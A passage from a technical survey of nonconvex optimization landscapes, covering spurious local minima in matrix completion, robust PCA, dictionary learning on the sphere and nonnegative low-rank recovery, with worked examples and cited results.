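Ma's proof for the fully observed case, given earlier, relies on the critical points being eigenvectors of M, which they no longer are when entries are missing. Ge, Lee and Ma therefore looked for a proof that uses only sums over entries. For rank 1, let M = zzᵀ with ‖z‖ = 1, and let x be a local minimum of ½‖M − xxᵀ‖².

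1. The slope along x is zero, which gives ⟨x, z⟩² = ‖x‖⁴.
2. The curvature along z is not negative, which gives ‖x‖² + 2⟨x, z⟩² ≥ 1. Since ⟨x, z⟩² ≤ ‖x‖², it follows that ‖x‖² ≥ 1/3.
3. The slope along z is zero, which gives ⟨x, z⟩(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0. By the first two steps ⟨x, z⟩² ≥ 1/9, so ‖x‖ = 1. Then ⟨x, z⟩² = 1, and x is z or −z.

The first step, for instance, uses the equation Σ (zᵢzⱼ − xᵢxⱼ)xᵢxⱼ = 0, summed over all entries. With random sampling, the sum runs over only the observed entries, but by the law of large numbers it is close to p times the full sum. The same is true of the other two steps, so all three conclusions hold up to a small error, and x must lie close to z or −z. Sun and Luo had already shown that the loss behaves like a strongly convex function near the ground truth, which completes the proof.

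The law of large numbers requires many terms of comparable size, so x must be incoherent as well, and the penalty ensures this. Suppose the largest coordinate of a critical point x has size t > 2α. The penalty pulls it toward zero with a force of at least λt³/2, while the observed entries push it outward with a force of at most 4pμ²t. These forces balance at a critical point, so t² ≤ 8pμ²/λ. With λ = pμ²/α², no coordinate of a critical point can exceed 3α.

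### One direction for all the problems

Ge, Jin and Zheng simplified this proof by using the direction Δ = U − U\* for completion as well as for sensing. As before, U\* is the true factor rotated to lie as close as possible to U, E = UUᵀ − M is the error, and ‖·‖ₘ² is the measured size. For a loss f that includes a penalty Q, the curvature along Δ is

‖ΔΔᵀ‖ₘ² − 3‖E‖ₘ² + 4⟨∇f, Δ⟩ + (curvature of Q along Δ) − 4⟨∇Q, Δ⟩.

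This holds at every U, not only at critical points. In matrix sensing with δ = 1/10 there is no penalty, and the first two terms add up to at most −0.4σ‖Δ‖², where σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of M. If the gradient is shorter than σ‖Δ‖/20, the third term can cancel at most half of that bound, so the curvature along the unit vector Δ/‖Δ‖ is at most −σ/5. So at every U other than a true factor, either the gradient has length at least σ‖Δ‖/20 or the loss curves downward toward the nearest true factor.

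For completion, the penalty first forces every nearly critical U to be incoherent. Sampling then nearly preserves the relevant sizes, so the first two terms are again clearly negative, and the terms with Q are too small to change the sign. This argument needs p of order μ³r⁴κ⁴ log n / n. In the favorable case with r = 10, the bound on p now falls below 1 once the matrix has a little over 100,000 rows.

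Rectangular matrices, with factors L and R, raise a further difficulty. If L = diag(1/ε, ε) and R = diag(ε, 1/ε), the product LRᵀ is the identity for every ε, but L and R become arbitrarily large as ε shrinks. Stacking L on top of R gives a factor W, and WWᵀ contains LLᵀ and RRᵀ as well as LRᵀ. The data involve only LRᵀ. The balancing term makes up for this because

4‖LRᵀ‖² + ‖LᵀL − RᵀR‖² = ‖WWᵀ‖².

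With the balancing term, the loss controls the full size of WWᵀ, and the argument for the symmetric case applies. The required p rises to order μ⁴r⁶κ⁶ log n / n, where n is now the smaller dimension.

### How many entries are really needed

Any method needs at least on the order of nr log n entries. *Near-Optimal Nonconvex Matrix Completion* (Cai, Lu and You, 2026) compares the guarantees for several methods. The table combines some of these guarantees with those from the two landscape theorems, treating μ and κ as constants.

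| Guarantee | Observed entries, up to a constant | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation | nr log r log n | any |
| Benign landscape, 2016 | nr⁶ log²n | any |
| Benign landscape, 2017 | nr⁴ log n | any |
| Gradient descent on the factors | nr³ log³n | spectral |
| Riemannian gradient descent | nr log²n | multiscale |

A spectral start sets the unobserved entries to zero, rescales the matrix and keeps its r leading singular components. Riemannian gradient descent moves directly along the set of rank-r matrices instead of adjusting factors. Cai and colleagues use a multiscale start for this method. They estimate the largest components first, subtract them, and repeat on the remainder with a quarter of the previous threshold.

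The strongest guarantees for nonconvex methods come from tracking the iterates from a chosen starting point, not from analyzing the whole landscape. *Global Convergence Analysis of Vanilla Gradient Descent for Asymmetric Matrix Completion* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of analysis to show that the penalties are unnecessary. It proves that plain gradient descent from a spectral start converges at a linear rate without them, and that the factors stay nearly balanced. The landscape theorems describe a loss with penalties added, so they don't directly explain why gradient descent works on the loss without them.

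### Robust PCA

Robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) starts from a fully observed matrix in which some entries are badly wrong. The data are D = M + S, where M has low rank and S is sparse but may have very large entries. In video from a fixed camera, for example, M is the background and S contains the moving objects. M must again be incoherent, because a low-rank matrix concentrated in a few entries would look like sparse errors.

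Ge, Jin and Zheng minimize

min over S′ of ½‖LRᵀ + S′ − D‖², plus ⅛‖LᵀL − RᵀR‖²,

over the factors L and R. If errors affect at most a fraction α of each row and column, S′ may have nonzero entries in a fraction γα, where γ is a constant that leaves some slack. The entries of S′ may not exceed 2μrσ₁/n for an n × n matrix, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of M. This costs nothing, because incoherence limits the entries of M to half that size, so any larger entry of D must be corrupted and can be cut down in advance.

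If αμrκ⁵ is below a small constant, every local minimum satisfies LRᵀ = M. This condition is restrictive because κ is raised to the fifth power. With μ = 2, r = 10 and κ = 3, it requires the fraction α to be below 1/4860 (about 0.02%) of that constant.

The loss is not twice differentiable, because the best S′ changes abruptly as L and R move. The proof therefore fixes S′ at its best value for the current factors. The resulting loss equals the true loss at the current point and is at least as large everywhere else, so moving in any direction in which it curves downward also lowers the true loss. With S′ fixed, the loss is that of factoring the fully observed matrix D − S′, and its local minima are the best rank-r approximations of that matrix. The last step is to show that if LRᵀ is the best low-rank fit to D − S′, and S′ is the best sparse correction to LRᵀ, then LRᵀ = M.

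A common alternative is to minimize the sum of absolute errors, Σ |(LRᵀ)ᵢⱼ − Dᵢⱼ|, with no explicit S′. For positive rank-1 matrices, this loss has no spurious local minima even with many corrupted entries, according to *Exact Guarantees on the Absence of Spurious Local Minima* (2018). For higher ranks, *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA* (Gong, Lai and Ma, 2026) studies the landscape around the ground truth. A small change W in LRᵀ raises the loss on the clean entries and can lower it on the corrupted ones. The loss rises if, for every first-order change W, the corrupted entries contribute less than half of Σ |Wᵢⱼ|. This condition holds with high probability when each entry is corrupted with probability up to order 1/log n and the rank is at most of order √(n/μ)/log n. The ground truth is then a local minimum when the search rank equals r.

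Gong and colleagues show that, for any nonzero ground truth M and any nonempty set of positions, some errors in those positions make the loss lower elsewhere than at M. The ground truth can therefore be a spurious local minimum.

When the search rank exceeds r, the ground truth becomes a strict saddle, in a sense adapted to losses with kinks. Moving a spare column of L and one of R by a distance t each can change a single corrupted entry of LRᵀ by t² and no others, which lowers the loss by t². A method that avoids strict saddles should therefore move away from the ground truth. Yet with search rank 400 and true rank 200, a subgradient method started near zero recovered 10,000 × 8,000 matrices to a relative error of about 10⁻⁹, in less than half the time a convex method took. The saddle-avoidance theorems do not apply to a loss with kinks, and Gong and colleagues leave open why the method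 converges to the ground truth.

### Sampling that creates spurious minima

People tend to rate the kinds of films they watch, so real ratings are not sampled uniformly at random. *Non-Convex Matrix Completion Against a Semi-Random Adversary* (Cheng and Ge, 2018) studies a mild departure from uniform sampling, in which every entry appears with probability at least p and some appear more often. The extra entries are correct, but they can still create a spurious minimum.

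In their example, M is the all-ones matrix, the rows and columns fall into two equal groups, and entries within a group appear γ times as often as entries between groups. For a rank-1 factor equal to a on the first group and b on the second, the expected loss is proportional to

γ(a² − 1)² + γ(b² − 1)² + 2(ab − 1)².

The global minima are a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. Another critical point has a = β and b = −β, with β² = (γ − 1)/(γ + 1). For γ = 7, the loss there is 7, compared with 16 at the origin, and the fit predicts 0.75 within groups and −0.75 between them. The curvature in the direction that raises a and b together is proportional to γ(γ − 3), and all other curvatures are positive, so this point is a local minimum when γ > 3. Cheng and Ge proved this for γ between about 5.8 and 9.5. The threshold of 3 equals the sharp limit on the condition number in matrix sensing.

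The penalty on long rows doesn't help, because all coordinates of the wrong answer have the same size. Spectral initialization can fail too. In a rank-2 example, uneven sampling makes one of the two leading singular vectors perpendicular to the true column space. Convex relaxation is unaffected, since extra correct entries only add constraints that M already satisfies. Cheng and Ge repair the factored method with a nearly linear-time algorithm that reweights the observed entries to resemble a uniform sample. All local minima of the reweighted, penalized loss are then close to M, though not necessarily equal to it.

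Sampling can also depend on the entries' values, as when viewers skip films they expect to dislike. *Symmetric Matrix Completion with ReLU Sampling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where only the nonnegative entries are visible. Gradient descent from a random start typically stalled at a wrong critical point, although it succeeded with a uniform sample of only 20% of the entries. The loss is still well behaved near the ground truth, and in the paper's experiments gradient descent always reached it from a specially designed starting point.

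### Exponentially many minima

Yalcin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems*, constructed incoherent matrices that are easy to complete but have exponentially many spurious minima. A 3 × 3 case shows the mechanism. Let M = xxᵀ with x = (1, ε, 1) and 0 < ε < 1, and suppose that only M₁₃ and its mirror image M₃₁ are missing. The answer follows at once from M₁₃ = M₁₂M₂₃/M₂₂ = 1. For a factor (a, b, c), the loss is

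(a² − 1)² + (b² − ε²)² + (c² − 1)² + 2(ab − ε)² + 2(bc − ε)².

At (1, 0, −1), the loss is 4ε² + ε⁴, the gradient is zero, and the Hessian is positive definite for every ε below 1. The first coordinate pulls b toward ε and the third pulls it just as strongly toward −ε, so b stays at zero. The fit predicts −1 for the missing entry.

Removing the observations M₁₁ and M₃₃ leaves no spurious minima. The remaining entries still determine M, but (1, 0, −1) becomes a strict saddle. Yalcin and colleagues generalize this to any rank, proving that adding correct observations to a pattern with no spurious minima can create exponentially many of them.

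The number of minima grows with the length of the chain. Suppose x alternates between values near 1 and values near 0, and we observe only the diagonal and the entries next to it. If the small values were exactly zero, every choice of signs for the large ones would fit the data equally well. When the small values are slightly nonzero, only one choice is correct, up to a global sign, but a local minimum remains near each of the others. A 20 × 20 matrix of this kind has at least 1,022 spurious minima. From a random start, gradient descent with very small steps reaches the ground truth with probability at most of order 2^(−n/2). The row penalty does not remove these minima either.

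This is consistent with the 2016 theorem, because uniform random sampling at a high enough rate is very unlikely to produce such a pattern. But it shows that incoherence and a unique, easily computed answer do not guarantee a benign landscape.

### Measuring how hard an instance is

The spurious minima in the chain come from a nearby problem with several solutions. In experiments on 20 × 20 matrices, Yalcin and colleagues found that gradient descent almost always failed on problems close to one with several solutions and did much better on problems further away. They proposed using the distance from such a problem as a measure of difficulty.

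Zhang, Yalcin and colleagues developed the idea for rank-1 matrices M = uuᵀ whose entries carry weights Cᵢⱼ in the loss, with weight zero for an unobserved entry. They scale C and u so that the absolute values in each add up to 1. The difficulty of an instance is 1 divided by the smallest value of

θ‖C − C′‖₁ + (1 − θ)‖u − u′‖₁

over all instances (C′, u′) with more than one solution, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and θ sets the balance between the two terms.

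A graph shows which instances have several solutions. It has a node for each nonzero coordinate of u and an edge for each observed entry, with diagonal entries as loops. If the graph is disconnected, reversing the sign of u on one component leaves the observed entries unchanged. If the graph is bipartite, doubling u on one side and halving it on the other also leaves them unchanged. Apart from a condition on the zero coordinates, the solution is ambiguous only in these two cases. In the 3 × 3 example, the middle node disappears at ε = 0, which disconnects the other two, so the difficulty grows without limit as ε shrinks.

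This measure can be used to identify easy problems that RIP does not cover. In one family, u has m equal nonzero coordinates, the diagonal entries have weight 1, and the off-diagonal entries among those coordinates have weight w. There are no spurious minima when w is above a threshold of order 1/m, and exponentially many when it is below another threshold of the same order. In simulations with every coordinate nonzero, the change occurred within about 5% of w = 1/(m + 1). For m = 100, gradient descent therefore succeeds at condition numbers near 100, while arguments from RIP only apply up to 3.

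For general rank-1 instances the results are weaker. Zhang, Yalcin and colleagues prove that, for two particular choices of θ, there are no spurious minima when the difficulty is close to its lowest possible value. But high difficulty does not imply spurious minima. For example, if u = (1, 0), with weight 1 on M₁₁ and a tiny weight on the other entries, the only local minima are u and −u. This instance is still arbitrarily close to one where only M₁₁ is observed, which leaves the second coordinate of u undetermined. A modified difficulty measure counts only ambiguous instances whose solutions are isolated and whose nonzero weights and coordinates are not too small. Spurious minima must exist when this measure is above some threshold, but the proof gives no value for the threshold.

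## Dictionary learning on the sphere

Dictionary learning also splits a matrix into two factors, but it relies on sparsity instead of low rank. Each data vector is a combination of a few vectors called atoms, and both the atoms and the combinations are unknown. In matrix form, Y = AX. The N columns of Y are the data vectors, each with n entries. The m columns of the dictionary A are the atoms, and most entries of X are zero.

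Sun, Qu and Wright (2015), in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I*, proved a landscape theorem for the complete case, in which A is square and invertible. The solution is still not unique, because reordering the atoms or flipping their signs, with matching changes to X, leaves Y unchanged. A dictionary of 10 atoms therefore has 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equally good versions. These versions are isolated, whereas the solutions of low-rank recovery form a continuum. Sun and colleagues point out that isolated solutions make convex relaxation difficult, because a convex set that contains several solutions also contains their averages, which are generally not solutions.

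### One sparse direction at a time

Sun and colleagues look for one row of X at a time. For any vector q, the product qᵀY = (qᵀA)X is a weighted sum of the rows of X. If qᵀA has a single nonzero entry, the sum is a multiple of one row and therefore sparse. Other choices of q mix several rows, which usually leaves fewer zeros. They therefore search for a q that makes qᵀY as sparse as possible. Repeating the search gives the other rows, and solving linear equations then gives A.

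The number of nonzero entries is a discontinuous function of q, so Sun and colleagues replace it with a smooth version of the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm). They minimize

f(q) = (1/N) Σₖ h(qᵀyₖ), with h(z) = τ log cosh(z/τ),

over vectors q of length 1, where yₖ is the k-th data vector. The function h is close to |z| minus a constant when |z| is much larger than τ, and it is rounded near zero. Fixing the length of q excludes the useless answer q = 0, but it makes the problem nonconvex, because the sphere is not a convex set. An earlier method set the largest entry of qᵀY to 1 instead. That leads to linear programs, but the method provably breaks down when each data vector uses more than about √n atoms.

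If the atoms are orthonormal, the q that isolates a row is the matching atom. For other invertible dictionaries, multiplying the data by (YYᵀ)^(−1/2) makes the atoms nearly orthonormal, up to scale. The analysis can therefore assume A = I, whose atoms are the coordinate vectors e₁, …, eₙ, since any other orthonormal dictionary only rotates the landscape.

### Two and three dimensions

In the simplest data, every vector is a multiple of a single atom, and the loss becomes h(q₁) + … + h(qₙ). For n = 2, write q = (cos t, sin t), where t is the angle from e₁. The slope is then

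cos t · tanh(sin t/τ) − sin t · tanh(cos t/τ).

With τ = 0.1, the landscape between an atom and the equal mixture of both atoms looks like this:

| Angle from e₁ | Loss | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.93 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 5° | 0.96 | 0.61 | 4.0 |
| 10° | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.0 |
| 20° | 1.14 | 0.60 | −1.2 |
| 45° | 1.28 | 0 | −1.4 |

The loss is strongly convex close to the atom. Farther out the slope is large, and near the mixture it shrinks but the curvature is negative. The pattern repeats around the circle, with minima at ±e₁ and ±e₂ and a maximum halfway between each pair of neighboring minima.

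Saddles first appear in three dimensions. Gilboa, Buchanan and Wright (2018), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent*, showed that the critical points are the nonzero vectors with entries −1, 0 and 1, scaled to length 1. For n = 3 there are 26, which point from the center of a cube to its 6 face centers, 12 edge midpoints and 8 corners. The face centers are the signed atoms and the only minima, the edge midpoints are saddles, and the corners are maxima. At the saddle (1, 1, 0)/√2, again with τ = 0.1, the curvature is −1.4 along the arc between e₁ and e₂, and 8.6 in the direction of e₃.

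In n dimensions there are 3ⁿ − 1 critical points, and 2n of them are minima, or 20 out of 59,048 when n = 10. At a critical point that mixes k atoms, the loss has k − 1 directions of negative curvature, so every saddle is strict.

### Data that mix many atoms

Real data vectors use more than one atom. Sun and colleagues assume that each entry of X is nonzero with probability θ, independently of the others, and that the nonzero entries are standard Gaussians.

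To see why the atoms remain the best directions, take infinitely many data vectors and replace h by the absolute value. Suppose a data vector y uses the atoms in a set S, and let q_S be q with all other coordinates set to zero. Then qᵀy is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖q_S‖, so the loss is √(2/π) times the average of ‖q_S‖. Since ‖q_S‖ ≤ 1, we have ‖q_S‖ ≥ ‖q_S‖², and the average of ‖q_S‖² is θ. The loss is therefore at least √(2/π)θ, and it equals this bound only if ‖q_S‖ is always 0 or 1, which for θ < 1 means that q is a signed atom.

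The gap between the loss at an atom and the loss at an equal mixture of atoms shrinks as the data become denser. In two dimensions, the loss at the equal mixture is √2 − (√2 − 1)θ times the loss at an atom. The mixture's loss is therefore 37% higher when θ = 0.1, 21% higher when θ = 1/2, and no higher when θ = 1. When θ = 1, no method could find the atoms, because the data have the same distribution in every direction.

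This identifies only the global minima. To rule out other local minima, Sun and colleagues divide the area around each signed atom into three regions and treat the loss as a function of the part of q perpendicular to the atom. Let r be the sine of the angle between q and the atom. If the atoms are orthonormal, then for some constant c > 0 the following bounds hold with high probability.

| Distance r from the atom | Property of the loss |
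|---|---|
| up to τ/(4√2) | curvature of at least cθ/τ in every direction |
| from there to 1/(20√5), about 0.022 | slope away from the atom of at least cθ |
| from there to √(1 − 1/(4n)) | curvature along the line from the atom of at most −cθ |

The large-gradient region ends 1.3° from the atom, and negative curvature covers nearly all the rest. The regions around the 2n signed atoms together cover the sphere, because every unit vector has a coordinate with absolute value at least 1/√n. The objective therefore has exactly 2n local minima, one very close to each signed atom.

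With finite data, these minima can have slightly different losses, so some can be spurious in the strict sense, but each one gives a good approximation to a row of X. The theorem guarantees recovery of the ground truth up to symmetry and a small error, which is what matters here.

### Sparsity, sample size and speed

The landscape theorem holds for θ < 1/2, and the full recovery algorithm works for θ < 1/3. A data vector can therefore use a constant fraction of the atoms, far more than the √n possible with linear programming. Sparsity of the coefficients seems to matter more than their independence. When Sun and colleagues plotted the landscape for correlated coefficients in three dimensions, it kept its shape as long as the coefficients were sparse.

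The sample size is much less favorable. For orthonormal atoms, the theorem requires

N ≥ C n³ log(n/(τθ)) / (τ²θ²),

where τ must be below a constant times the smaller of θ/n and n^(−5/4). For fixed θ, N then grows like n^5.5 log n. For 8 × 8 image patches, where n = 64, the factor n^5.5 alone is about 8.6 billion. If the atoms are not orthonormal, the bound grows like n⁹ and like the eighth power of the dictionary's condition number. Sun and colleagues suspect that their analysis is wasteful.

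Their experiment with photographs supports this. They cut each 512 × 512 image into 4,096 patches and learned a whole orthonormal dictionary by alternately updating A and X. For each image, the final L1 norms from 100 random starts differed by less than 0.1%. This shows that the problem can be easy in practice, but it does not confirm the theorem's explanation, because photographs do not follow the random model, 4,096 is far below the theorem's sample size, and the experiment used a different loss.

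*Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (2015) proves its guarantee for a trust-region method, which repeatedly minimizes a quadratic model of the loss within a small neighborhood. Gilboa and colleagues later proved a polynomial bound on the running time of plain gradient descent from a random start when the atoms are orthonormal. In the simple model with one atom per data vector, descent with very small steps goes to the atom that has the largest coordinate in the starting point. It can reach a saddle or maximum only if two or more coordinates tie for largest. Negative curvature widens any lead geometrically, so near-ties add little time. This depends on the loss curving downward in the directions leading away from the ties. Strict saddles alone would not ensure it, as the exponential-time examples of Du and colleagues show.

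### More atoms than dimensions

People often prefer an overcomplete dictionary, with m > n, because it can represent the data with fewer atoms per vector. The reduction to a sparse direction then fails. The vector qᵀA has m entries but q has only n, so in general no q can isolate one row of X. If the atoms are nearly orthogonal, however, setting q equal to an atom makes one entry of qᵀA equal to 1 and the others small.

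In *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019) look for such directions by maximizing the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of qᵀY on the sphere. They assume that the atoms have length 1, that AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity, and that the inner products between different atoms are small. They prove that every critical point is then either a strict saddle or close to a signed atom, provided m is at most about 3n.

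Even this limit is optimistic for realistic sizes. With the theorem's most favorable constants, a dictionary with m = 2n needs all inner products between atoms to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁶. A set of 2n unit vectors in n dimensions can be that close to orthogonal only when n exceeds 30 billion. The theorem also guarantees only approximate recovery of one atom and gives no convergence rate.

In experiments with the infinite-data version of the loss, descent from random starts succeeded up to about m = n². Qu and colleagues suspect that there are no spurious minima in this range either, but they do not rule out that such minima exist and descent avoids them.

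Most practical methods instead optimize the dictionary and the coefficients together, and the global landscape of that problem is largely unknown. One example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to find interpretable directions in the activations of a larger one. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under an approximation for very sparse features, such models can reach zero loss, and therefore a global minimum, without recovering any true feature.

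Tang and colleagues also give an example with two features, e₁ and e₂, and two hidden units, of which only the more active one contributes to the output. The first unit responds equally to both features and outputs (½, ½), while the second never responds. The loss is 1, although one unit per feature would give zero. They show that changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot improve the fit while the same unit stays active. The point is in fact a spurious local minimum. After any small change to both the encoder and the decoder, the first unit is still the more active one for both features, and a single unit can only produce a rank-1 approximation of the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose squared error is at least 1.

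### What symmetry explains

In their survey of symmetric problems, Zhang and colleagues contrast the rotations of low-rank recovery with the discrete symmetries of dictionary learning. Rotations are easier to remove, since replacing U with UUᵀ merges all the rotated copies into one and often makes the problem convex. Sign changes and permutations usually cannot be removed so easily, so understanding the nonconvex landscape matters more in dictionary learning.

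Equal mixtures of atoms are critical points because of symmetry. Swapping the two coordinates of (1, 1)/√2 leaves the point and the loss unchanged but reverses the direction from one atom to the other. The slope in that direction therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero.

The curvature at the mixture depends on the loss. On the circle, with infinite data and orthonormal atoms, the fourth-power loss is a constant minus a multiple of cos 4t, and its only minima are the signed atoms. The function −cos 4t − ½ cos 8t has the same symmetries and the same global minima, where its value is −1.5. But at the mixtures its value is 0.5 and its curvature is −16 + 32 = 16, so each mixture is a spurious local minimum. In dictionary learning, the negative curvature that separates the copies comes from a loss that is lower for sparse or spiky vectors.

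### Why the symmetry of neurons is not enough

A network's hidden neurons also have a permutation symmetry, because reordering them along with their weights leaves the output unchanged. But the sphere problem has only one unknown vector, and recovering any of the 2n signed atoms counts as success. In a network, many neurons train at once and must match different targets. Two neurons can converge to the same target and leave another unmatched, and this arrangement is not a symmetric copy of the correct solution.

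The same thing happens in clustering, where the order of the cluster centers is arbitrary. According to Zhang and colleagues, the landscape is benign for two balanced, identical clusters. For three or more Gaussian clusters, *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016) proves that some well-separated mixtures have local optima arbitrarily worse than the true centers, even with infinite data. In these optima, two centers share one cluster while a single center covers two others.

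In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026), Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues found similar minima in a network with two ReLU neurons that learns to imitate another network of the same size. They assumed infinite Gaussian data, no biases, and output weights that are always optimal for the current neurons. If the two target neurons have output weights of the same sign, every local minimum is global. If the signs are opposite, there are spurious minima in which both learning neurons align with the same target neuron. Reordering the learning neurons leaves the loss unchanged in both cases, so this permutation symmetry does not explain why the landscape is benign when the signs match. *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows that spurious minima in larger two-layer ReLU networks also have different symmetries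 from the global minima.

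## Matrix recovery with nonnegative factors

The landscape proofs for matrix sensing, matrix completion and robust PCA first show that the fully observed problem has a benign landscape, and then that incomplete data change the loss too little to create new local minima. Zhang (2025), in *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima*, tested whether this reasoning still holds when the factors must be nonnegative. When the true rank is 1, the landscape is still benign with full observation, but an arbitrarily small loss of information can create spurious local minima. When the true rank is higher, they can appear even with full observation.

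Many applications need nonnegative factors because the entries stand for quantities such as brightness, word counts or membership in a cluster. The year after the first matrix theorems, *A Nonconvex Splitting Method for Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) noted that no one had yet characterized the local and global optima of this problem, and that it was unclear whether the existing proofs would extend to it.

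### The stability argument

In matrix sensing with full observation, the loss at every wrong critical point curves downward toward the nearest true factor. A restricted isometry constant δ below 1/5 weakens this negative curvature without changing its sign. Ge and colleagues treat noise and approximately low-rank matrices the same way, as another small term in the loss.

A small smooth change to a benign loss generally does not create a new local minimum. It cannot cancel a large slope, and near a strict saddle it can move the critical point but cannot remove the downward curvature. Proofs use the same reasoning to extend results from the population loss to the empirical loss. Extending the matrix results to deep networks would also involve changing the loss, but the change would be far larger.

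The argument assumes that the parameters can move in both directions along a line. If the loss curves downward along the line, at least one direction leads to a lower loss, whatever the slope, but a constraint can rule out that direction.

### One nonnegative factor, fully observed

Under the constraint, a point is a local minimum if no nearby point with nonnegative entries has a lower loss. The gradient there need not be zero. An entry of the factor that is zero cannot decrease, so the loss may slope upward as that entry increases.

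When the ground truth is a rank-1 matrix M = zzᵀ with z ≥ 0 and every entry is observed, a short proof shows that the landscape is benign. Take one column u ≥ 0 and the loss ½‖uuᵀ − zzᵀ‖², whose gradient is 2(‖u‖²u − ⟨z, u⟩z). Suppose u is a nonzero local minimum.

1. Stretching and shrinking u are both allowed, so the slope along u is zero. This gives ‖u‖² = ⟨z, u⟩, and therefore ‖u‖ ≤ ‖z‖.
2. Adding a small multiple of z is also allowed, so the slope along z is not negative. This gives ‖u‖ ≥ ‖z‖.
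3. The two lengths are therefore equal, and ⟨z, u⟩ = ‖u‖‖z‖, which means that u = z.

The only other candidate is u = 0, where the loss curves downward along z. A similar argument works for any search rank.

### Small changes that create minima

Zhang proved that this result no longer holds under partial observation. For every δ > 0, there are measurements with RIP constant δ and a nonnegative rank-1 ground truth for which the constrained loss has a spurious local minimum. Raising the search rank does not fix this as long as the sum of the search rank and the true rank is at most the size of the matrix. Without the nonnegativity constraint, any δ below 1/2 would rule out such minima.

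A 2 × 2 example shows how this can happen. Let M = diag(1, 0) and u = (u₁, u₂), and consider

½‖uuᵀ − M‖² + ε(1 − u₁²)(u₁u₂ − u₂²).

For small positive ε, this is the loss for three slightly distorted measurements of the matrix, with δ about 1.22ε. It is zero at the correct answer, (1, 0). At (0, √ε) it is ½(1 − ε²), which is almost as high as at the origin. The slope in u₂ there is zero and the curvature is 4ε, so changing u₂ raises the loss. In u₁ the loss changes by about

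ε^(3/2)u₁ − u₁².

For small positive u₁ the first term is larger, so the loss rises. Making u₁ negative would lower the loss, but u₁ must be nonnegative. The point is therefore a strict local minimum. The curvature toward the ground truth is still negative, as in the stability argument, but because the loss slopes upward in that direction, negative curvature no longer rules out a minimum.

Adding columns does not remove the local minimum. If the first row is zero and each of the r entries in the second row is √(ε/r), a small increase in any entry of the first row raises the loss, so this point is a local minimum for every r.

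When ε is small, the trap is very small. For ε = 0.01, the loss rises by only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, until u₁ reaches about 0.0005. A run that arrives with a slightly larger u₁ escapes. So the example refutes the claim that small changes create no minima, but it doesn't show that gradient descent often fails when δ is small.

A kink in an unconstrained loss can have the same effect as the boundary at u₁ = 0. This happens in robust phase retrieval, which recovers a vector from the squares of its random projections by minimizing the average absolute error. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026) shows that in dimension d ≥ 4, the expected number of spurious minima grows at least as fast as n^(d/2 − 1), where n is the number of measurements.

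The 2 × 2 example depends on the zero in the ground truth. If every entry of z is positive and the search rank is 1, the stability argument works for small enough δ. The loss then decreases from the origin in every allowed direction, and the constraint has no effect close to z. How small δ must be depends on the smallest entry of z.

Robust PCA shows a similar dependence. *Exact Guarantees on the Absence of Spurious Local Minima* assumes strictly positive factors and tolerates a fraction of corrupted entries of order 1/κ⁴, where κ is now the ratio of the largest to the smallest entry of the true factor. The guarantee weakens as the smallest entry approaches zero, and the paper uses the factor (1, 1, 0) to illustrate that spurious solutions can appear when zeros are allowed. Zeros are unavoidable in clustering because each data point belongs to only one cluster.

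### Two clusters

Once the true rank exceeds 1, spurious minima can appear even with full observation. Zhang's example is a clustering problem. Suppose there are four data points, the first three in one cluster and the last in another. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if points i and j share a cluster and 0 otherwise, so

M = 
| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
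| **3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The true rank and the search rank are both 2. A correct U has rows (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each column marks one cluster.

Now let the first three rows be (1, 1)/√2 and the last row (0, 0). This fits the large block exactly and misses the single 1, so the loss ½‖UUᵀ − M‖² is ½. Changing the last row to (a, b) has two effects. It raises the last diagonal entry toward 1, which lowers the loss, but it also creates six unwanted off-diagonal entries of size (a + b)/√2. To leading order, the loss changes by

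½[3(a + b)² − 2(a² + b²)].

If a and b are nonnegative, (a + b)² is at least a² + b², so the change is at least ½(a² + b²). Small adjustments to the first three rows cannot reverse this, because the large block already fits exactly and the unwanted entries stay almost as large. The point is therefore a spurious local minimum.

If negative entries were allowed, setting b = −a would make the unwanted entries zero. The loss would then be exactly ½(1 − 2a²)², which reaches zero at a = 1/√2. That solution is the correct U rotated by 45 degrees, but its last row has a negative entry. The stability argument relies on moving toward the nearest rotated copy of the ground truth, and here the nonnegativity constraint excludes that copy.

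The same construction works for any search rank r if the large block has more than r rows. A 3 × 3 block is enough for r = 2, and r = 3 needs a 4 × 4 block. For a fixed matrix, a large enough search rank removes this trap, but no search rank removes it for every matrix.

### How gradient descent gets stuck

A path leads out of the trap in the clustering example without raising the loss, so the trap is not a bad basin. The first three rows can rotate together from (1, 1)/√2 to (1, 0) while the last row stays at zero. The large block still fits, so the loss stays at ½. Increasing the second entry of the last row from 0 to 1 then lowers the loss to zero. After a rotation of just under 10 degrees, increasing this entry already lowers the loss.

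But the loss is flat along part of this path, so gradient descent does not follow it. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then sets any negative entries to zero. Near the trap, it shrinks a at a rate proportional to a + 3b, and b at a rate proportional to 3a + b. Whichever reaches zero first stays there, and the other then decays to zero too. Without the projection, the difference a − b would keep growing and gradient descent would leave the trap.

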